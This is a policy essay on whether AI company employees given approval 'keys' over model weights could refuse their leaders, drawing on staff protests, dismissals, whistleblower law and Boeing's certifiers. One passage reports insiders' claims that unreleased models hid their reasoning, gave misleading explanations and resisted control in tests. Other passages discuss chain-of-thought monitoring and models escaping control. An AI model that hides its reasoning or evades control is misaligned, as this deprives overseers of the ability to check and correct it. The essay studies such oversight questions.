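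Being a keyholder would make her job references awkward. If the request was confidential, she couldn't tell another employer why she had refused it, while her former managers could describe her as difficult to work with. A rival's leadership might also be wary of someone known for blocking a chief executive. Other employers would admire her for it if they knew. Kokotajlo went on to lead a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, but he could explain in public why he had left because he had not signed the agreement.

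A keyholder on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. She may fear moving her children out of their school more than losing $750,000. Visa holders did threaten to resign from OpenAI in 2023, but they were supporting the chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A keyholder who refused alone would have neither advantage. A company could appoint only citizens and permanent residents, but that would exclude some of the people who know its models best.

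A leader can put pressure on a keyholder without dismissing her, by giving her a smaller equity award next year, passing her over for promotion or moving her to a dull project. Each of these is easier to explain than a dismissal, and she would struggle to prove that her vote was the cause.

### Options, wages and a takeover at Polaroid

Research on other companies suggests that equity can discourage employees from exposing wrongdoing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined the stock options that companies accused of financial misreporting gave to ordinary employees. These companies granted more options during the alleged misreporting than in other years, and more than similar companies that faced no accusation. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were also less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers.

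The researchers interpret this as management discouraging staff from speaking up, since exposure would lower the share price and so the value of the options. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show what managers intended. Options may simply be a cheap way to pay people when a company's share price is inflated. Staff who believed in the company might also have accepted more options and been less suspicious.

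The option's exercise price matters too. An option to buy at the current share price can lose all its value after a modest fall, whereas Anthropic's older options would keep most of theirs. If the share price fell 5% from $97.17, someone with an option to buy at $2.91 would lose about 5% of her gain, while someone with an option to buy at $83 would lose about a third. So the employees in the study may have been under more pressure, for each dollar they held, than Anthropic's early staff would be.

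Pay can also lead staff to defend their managers against outsiders. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who benefits from running a company but owns little of it. He can offer the workers high wages under long-term contracts, mostly at the shareholders' expense. This makes the company less attractive to a buyer. It also gives the workers a reason to help him, because a new owner would want to cut their pay. They can refuse to sell their shares to the buyer or lobby against the takeover.

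The model predicts that wages will be higher where managers own less of the company. OpenAI seems to fit, since Fortune reports that Altman has no equity in it. But Anthropic's staff are also extremely well paid, and each of its founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Competition for researchers is a simpler explanation for the high pay at both companies. The alliance between managers and employees could still arise without anyone planning it. Employees who think their pay depends on the current leaders have a reason to protect those leaders from a board or an outside trustee, and a key would give them another way to do so.

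In 1988, the camera company Polaroid used employee shares to defend against a takeover. Shamrock Holdings, an investment company owned by Roy Disney's family, wanted to buy Polaroid, and Polaroid's board set up an employee share plan that held about 14% of the stock. Employees paid for much of it through a 5% pay cut. Under Delaware law, a hostile bidder generally had to wait three years to complete a merger unless its offer brought it at least 85% of the shares. If the employees kept their 14%, holders of just over 1% more could keep Shamrock below 85% by refusing to sell.

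Shamrock sued, and in January 1989 a Delaware court upheld the plan as fundamentally fair. Two months later Shamrock gave up. By then Polaroid had also sold a large block of stock to a friendly investor and arranged to buy back shares, so the employee plan was only part of the defence.

The employees could decide confidentially whether to sell to Shamrock. The board could not order them to refuse, but it evidently expected many of them to prefer their existing managers. Shamrock withdrew before that expectation was decisively tested. Any company that gives keys to staff and promises them a secret vote may face the same problem, because secrecy protects employees who disagree with the leadership but doesn't change the votes of those who share its interests.

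Anthropic's new share structure may allow something similar. Its Class E shares give employees other than the founders votes on a limited set of matters but no financial return, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses a majority of the board. If so, staff could help the founders overrule the company's main independent overseer, or restrain the founders by withholding their votes.

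thezvi adds that the number of Class E shares an employee holds depends almost entirely on how much stock she has pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore have given up a good deal of personal wealth. They may still care about the share price, because the charities they chose would lose money if it fell.

### Can shareholding make a keyholder more careful?

Defenders of employee keyholders can reply that shareholders also lose from a scandal. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large for the company to insure against, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Someone with $7 million in the company has a strong financial reason to prevent such an incident.

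Suppose the action in the invented example has a 30% chance of causing a scandal that halves the share price. The expected loss on $7 million of shares is $1.05 million, almost exactly the keyholder's cost of blocking the action. But her refusal prevents that loss only if it decides the outcome. If the chance of that is 15%, the expected benefit to her falls to about $160,000, while the dismissal risk still costs her $750,000. All five keyholders might be richer if the action were blocked, yet each might still do better financially by consenting.

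The reply is also weaker for a seizure of power than for a reckless test. A scandal hurts shareholders only if it becomes public, and a leader whom nobody can check may be able to keep it secret. His success might even raise the share price, though shareholders would then own part of a company whose leader could ignore their rights. A keyholder who understood this would have reasons to refuse unrelated to her shares, such as not wanting to live under such a person.

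Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' returns. The company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason. An employee's refusal on safety grounds should therefore surprise investors less. The board would also have a legal basis for defending the employee, although its duty doesn't prevent a manager from dismissing her.

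Another reply is that people who are already rich can afford to refuse. If the invented keyholder's holdings were six times larger, at $24 million vested and $18 million unvested, they would be close to the average at Anthropic, and her expected cost of refusing would rise to about $6.4 million. But in the worst case, where she loses her job and the share price falls by 5%, she would still have $22.8 million before tax. Even the original keyholder would have $3.8 million. Neither would have to worry about paying the rent, so the million-dollar figure is less frightening than it first looks.

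This reply is persuasive for long-serving employees but much less so for recent hires, who have almost no vested equity. A company that wanted financially secure keyholders could choose them from its earliest staff. But wealth did not make OpenAI's senior employees neutral in 2023, when those with the most money at stake reportedly drafted the letter. The employees who can best afford to refuse an AI company's founders have also often worked with them longest, and may trust them too much to want to refuse.

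## What has happened when AI company staff opposed their leaders?

The 25% risk of dismissal in the previous section's example was invented, and no public data can supply a real figure. But AI company staff have opposed their leaders often enough to show how leaders tend to respond. Staff have mostly signed letters, resigned, warned executives in private or talked to outsiders, and have hardly ever withheld an approval. Some of these acts are much closer than others to what a keyholder would do.

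### Letters with 4,000, 13 and 1,200 names

In early 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it. About a dozen people resigned. Management first defended the work as non-offensive, but in June it told staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Nobody seems to have lost their job for signing.

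The success was partly temporary, because Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. It had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it fired more the following week. Google said it fired them for disruption, not for their opinions, and occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter.

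A smaller protest at Google in 2018 came closer to a keyholder's refusal. In June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. According to one source, a senior executive heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another source said only that the engineers had got it scaled down. By either account, the engineers changed Google's plans without a petition, because the company needed them to do the work.

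Far fewer people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 than signed the Maven letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

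All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, so they evidently thought that signing openly could harm them. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had previously released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. No company appears to have adopted the letter's principles in full.

By contrast, employees had little to fear from signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. One early copy of the statement listed 1,171 names, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after publication. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

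Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed it, as thezvi notes. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing. Meta declined to comment, although its AI division's chief scientist had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their companies' leaders, so the letter is not evidence that staff would defy them.

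The signatories did not fully agree either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Sam Altman said the same week that the industry might have to pace AI development. The letter may have encouraged him, but he also cited the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had just disclosed, as a reason for asking such questions.

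### Resignations and closed teams

By mid-May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, and the others had left by choice. Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

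OpenAI shut the team down the same week and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. With both team leaders gone, a reorganisation may have made sense, but Leike's resignation did not get his team the computing power he wanted. He later joined Anthropic, where he could work on the same problems but had no influence over OpenAI's models.

Transformer also found that four safety-minded employees appear not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return: Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. A board looking for independent keyholders in December 2023 might well have started with these four, but all of them had left the company by the middle of May 2024.

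OpenAI has since closed at least two more teams with a similar purpose. In October 2024, as Miles Brundage left the company, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it reassigned the members of its Mission Alignment team and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. None of these teams is known to have had a formal veto, and nobody has shown that OpenAI closed them to silence anyone.

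The closures still matter to keyholding, because closing a team lets a company remove an officeholder without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company's rules give one key to "the head of the Superalignment team". If the leadership closes the team, the head may keep her salary, her shares and even a senior title, but she loses the office that came with the key. She would have trouble proving retaliation, since reorganisations are common and she has lost no money.

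A keyholder who resigns in protest could make an abuse easier. Suppose a chief executive makes a request that needs the consent of three of five keyholders, and three refuse, which blocks it. One of the three then resigns in protest. If the leadership replaces her with someone who consents, three of the five are now willing and the action goes ahead. Her resignation would help to block it only if her seat stayed empty or someone outside the leadership filled it.

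Two resignations in February 2026 had little visible effect on company policy. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril, though he did not accuse the company of a specific breach. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her reasons in the *New York Times*, and OpenAI kept the advertisements.

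Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted much more attention. He left days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a real risk that their work would cause human extinction, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by the *Hindustan Times*. He reportedly gave up unvested equity.

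Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research soon afterwards. Coxon may have added to the pressure on them, but Amodei had already signed a letter along those lines in July, and Altman had raised the idea the same month. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that the resignation also drew lawmakers' attention. A resignation can evidently help start a public debate, but that debate would probably come too late for a keyholder who needs to stop one urgent request.

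### A memo to OpenAI's board

Most opposition inside a company probably takes the form of a private warning, which takes little effort and which managers can ignore. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, for example, got a reply but no new safeguards. Some people who raised concerns later lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

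Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is better documented. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when the company fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which summarises The Information's original report, it was unclear what they were alleged to have leaked. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

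Aschenbrenner gave his account in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he also sent the memo to some members of the board. According to Aschenbrenner, this angered the leadership, and HR gave him a formal warning.

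The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had written down some ideas about safety and security measures and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed anything sensitive. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing during the attempt to remove Altman. He said OpenAI told him when it fired him that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

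OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a different explanation. A spokeswoman said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She disputed much of what he had said about OpenAI's security, and added that the company had dealt with the 2023 breach of its messaging systems and told the board about it before he joined.

Aschenbrenner admits sending a document to outsiders, so OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint. The dispute is over whether the company would have dismissed him for this if he had never written to the board. No court or regulator appears to have examined the question. Dismissal did not ruin Aschenbrenner, who went on to run a large investment fund, but OpenAI lost an employee willing to take a security concern over his managers' heads.

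### Three dismissals at 2 p.m.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company was about a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper, co-written by Wang, arguing that companies should preserve this ability.

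Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what followed. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

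Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said its vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

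On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

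The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none of them in writing:

- Korbak wrote on X that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking and denied it. He called the firing "pretextual", KJZZ reports.
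- Wang said that the company cited repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed an employee for raising any. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that using Signal had broken the rules but was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access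 in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company gave no further specifics.

The company may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source, and the three researchers deny leaking anything, but outsiders can't check this. They may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were troublesome. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, many colleagues had probably done similar things without losing their jobs.

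The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and other groups in November. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral source, but their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because staff still don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

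Representative Greg Casar said he would send OpenAI "a demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams. No reply or official finding seems to be public, and none of the three appears to have sued.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both took a concern to someone on the board and shared a document with outside researchers after removing what they considered sensitive. OpenAI said it dismissed each of them for mishandling information. A company that wanted to remove a keyholder could do so on similar grounds without mentioning her vote. A careful keyholder might give the company such grounds, because checking a suspicious request may mean asking other people about it, perhaps including an outside expert. If the request is confidential, each of those conversations could break a rule.

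### Going to the press or to court

Other employees have gone to the press anonymously. In late November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said some unreleased models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations, and were at times difficult or impossible to control during tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

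Neither company contradicted them strongly. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Several Democratic politicians called for oversight. There is no sign so far that either company stopped training because of the report or found and punished the sources.

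The sources could speak because many people knew roughly the same things. If only five keyholders knew about a request and it leaked to Axios, the only suspects would be those five and whoever made the request. A keyholder who had just refused the request would be the obvious suspect, even if another keyholder was the source.

Former employees can speak more freely, but they can no longer withhold approval. In April 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that its planned restructuring would remove the nonprofit control that had persuaded some of them to join, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the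 attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the twelve can claim at most a small share of the credit.

### Reporting a danger and refusing to approve it

Most whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information, so they would not cover a keyholder who refuses an instruction. In the hardest case, the instruction is also legal. No general law stops a chief executive from opening a guardrail-free model that his own company built, and under California law an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid.

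| Law | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Refusing to take part in something illegal | Refusing to approve something lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protects some staff, if the danger is catastrophic | No clause | No clause |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No protection | Protected | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Would protect, if the danger is substantial and specific | No clause | No clause |
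| EU whistleblower directive | Mostly no protection | No clause | No clause |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Protected, if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected | Protected, if it poses such a danger |

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects "covered employees" who report a danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, according to the text on FindLaw. The term covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that causes injury or financial loss, so someone with a key to the weights would probably qualify.

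SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this leaves out attacks that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. An employee who reported a chief executive for using a model to plan a hacking campaign would therefore need to show that the executive had probably broken some other law. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

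Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. This would help a keyholder whose chief executive asks her to approve something plainly criminal. But if he has a plausible lawful reason, she would have to show that the action would have been illegal, and she may know too little about his plans to show this.

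SB 53 makes section 1102.5 more useful to employees because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking the framework therefore breaks state law, and LawAI concludes that any employee who reports this is protected. If a company's framework promised that the weights would be unlocked only with the keyholders' consent, an administrator who refused to bypass the keyholders would probably be refusing to take part in a violation. A keyholder who votes no has a weaker claim to protection, because the framework allows her to vote either way. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

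The federal bill covers more than SB 53 but has the same gap. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), employees and contractors could report security lapses that might let someone acquire a leading AI system "by theft or other means". They could also report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involved no violation of law and did not threaten 50 lives. But the bill protects only giving information and assisting official investigations. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

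A keyholder could try to get round the gap by telling her manager why she is refusing. Under SB 53, if she shows that this report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons. But the company could answer that it would dismiss anyone who blocked an authorised safety test, whatever they had told their manager. This defence might be stronger the more openly the company admits that it fired her for her vote.

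The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The directive also covers reports of some lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. In some respects it is more generous than the American laws. It can protect someone who goes to the press after official channels have failed, and it covers relatives who might face retaliation at work, which LawAI notes SB 53 does not. That may matter because many AI researchers are married to other AI researchers. However, the directive gives employees no general right to refuse an instruction.

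New York's Section 740 covers an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. A keyholder employed in New York who refused to unlock a model because she thought it could help someone make a biological weapon would have a decent argument that the law covers her. Her case would be harder if she refused because she feared that her chief executive was gathering too much power, since a court might not regard that as a danger to public safety.

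The companies' own policies add only limited protection. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its safety policy, and OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI could abide by that statement and still dismiss a keyholder for blocking work its leaders had approved.

None of the American laws in the table protects someone who reports a concern to METR or a journalist instead of an official or a manager. If OpenAI's three researchers sued under SB 53, they would probably have to rely on what they had told managers and directors. They would then have to show that a less readable chain of thought posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which would be hard because their warning was about future designs.

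The remedies may also come too late. A company could replace a keyholder and unlock the weights the next day, and giving her the job back would not undo that. The federal bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but an employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department and might wait 180 days before suing. SB 53 lets a judge grant a temporary order sooner, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

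### Refusing alone

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a single afternoon. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is willing to dismiss up to three people for opposing it, and picks them at random. Each person who signs a letter then has about a 0.3% chance of losing their job if 1,171 people sign, and about a 23% chance if 13 sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders can block a request by refusing it, and the company could dismiss all three.

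The successful letters are poor evidence about keyholders because the signers were harder to punish than a lone keyholder would be. Google could not sensibly dismiss 4,000 people over Maven, and it would have been odd for OpenAI or Anthropic to punish anyone for a letter that their own executives had signed. US labour law also gives some protection to employees who act together over their working conditions, but it usually would not cover a lone keyholder who refuses on grounds of public safety.

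Aschenbrenner's memo to the board is closer to a keyholder's situation. He acted under his own name on a confidential subject, and his managers knew what he had done. The nine engineers at Google come closest, because they withheld something the company needed. But they acted as a group and had skills that Google could not easily replace. A keyholder may be much easier to replace, so her protection has to come from the rules about who can take her key away.

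There is no well-known case of an AI company employee refusing an important request alone, prevailing, and keeping their job. Such cases may exist without being widely known, because neither the employee nor a chief executive who accepts the refusal has much reason to publicize it.

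## How have employees with approval powers fared in other industries?

AI companies have little experience with employees who can formally withhold approval, but other industries have relied on them for decades. Engineers at aircraft makers certify that designs meet safety rules, and pharmaceutical staff certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. Like employee keyholders, they can refuse something their employer wants.

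### Boeing's engineers as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. It has too few staff to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to engineers at the manufacturers. One of these engineers at Boeing, for example, might read a test report on flight-control software and decide whether it proves that the software complies with a federal regulation. If she isn't satisfied, Boeing needs better evidence or a different design. She decides on behalf of the FAA and must by law act independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays her.

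The FAA used to appoint individual certifiers itself, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005, companies with enough experience chose their own certifiers instead, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had about 1,500 certifiers, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers. The certifiers communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. This saved the specialists time, but an international review found that it also kept certifiers from raising concerns freely.

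A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. This is one person's recollection, and many of the earlier certifiers were also company employees. But it points to a real difference, because an FAA-appointed engineer had a career reason to refuse a bad design as well as one to approve it.

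The FAA also gave Boeing more of the certification work as the 737 MAX neared completion. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What certifiers said about pressure

That same month, Boeing surveyed its certifiers about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 certifiers took part, about a third of the total. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and four in five of that group had perceived it more than once. 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, certifiers mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

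Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, instead emphasised another result, that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Both findings can be true, because a certifier can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

The survey can't show how often certifiers gave in to pressure. Those who had felt pressured may have been more eager than others to respond, or more nervous about answering their employer, and some may have counted an ordinary argument about a deadline as pressure. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, which would be about 14% of Boeing's certifiers even if no one who didn't respond had ever felt pressured.

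The managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the aircraft's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

### Concerns that never reached the FAA

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically on the reading of a single sensor. It played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several certifiers had known about problems with the software or the sensors years earlier:

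- Four certifiers knew that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a situation he found "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a certifier agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
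- In 2015 a certifier asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.
- In 2016 a certifier raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues did not deal with these concerns properly, and the certifier did not take them to the FAA.

Some of these people raised their concerns internally. Nobody had required them to report such concerns to the regulator, and the committee accepts that not all of the lapses broke FAA rules. In these cases, employees' concerns seldom led them to refuse approval, and this was a bigger weakness in the system than Boeing overriding refusals. A certifier answers a narrow question, such as whether a test meets a particular regulation, and can honestly answer yes while knowing something alarming about the design. A keyholder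 would be in the same position if the company asked her only to confirm that a request for the weights was complete and came from the right person.

A certifier who did approach the FAA could not count on its support either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, one respondent complained that companies "just keep going up the chain" until they get the answer they want. Some 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees didn't report safety issues. Only a quarter of the staff answered, so that figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a regulator's employees face pressure too.

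### New protections and how they worked

Later in September 2020, the committee considered a bill to act on its findings, which its chairs introduced in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed the certifiers' position in three ways:

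1. The FAA must approve each certifier whom a company selects.
2. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a certifier from talking to FAA staff.
3. A supervisor at a maker of large airliners who interferes with a certifier's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment, and also giving the certifier other duties that conflict with the role.

In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its certifiers from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson the certifiers could go to with work-related concerns.

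The new law also ordered an outside review, which the FAA published in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The expert panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not ended them. Managers could still affect a certifier's salary and her place in Boeing's furlough ranking. Some certifiers said their managers had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

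After the reorganisation, some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. The supervisor who influenced a certifier's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of her certification work. The panel recommended that the FAA and Boeing consider removing such supervisors from the audit.

It is hard to tell how much safer the certifiers had become. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its changes had worked but received none, and the panel's own report gives no percentage to compare with the 39% from 2016. In a 2021 letter to Boeing, the FAA had reported that 35% of a small sample of certifiers raised concerns suggesting that they couldn't work independently, but the FAA had asked a different question, and too early to test most of the changes. Some interviewees also told the panel that Boeing's lawyers had briefed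 them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

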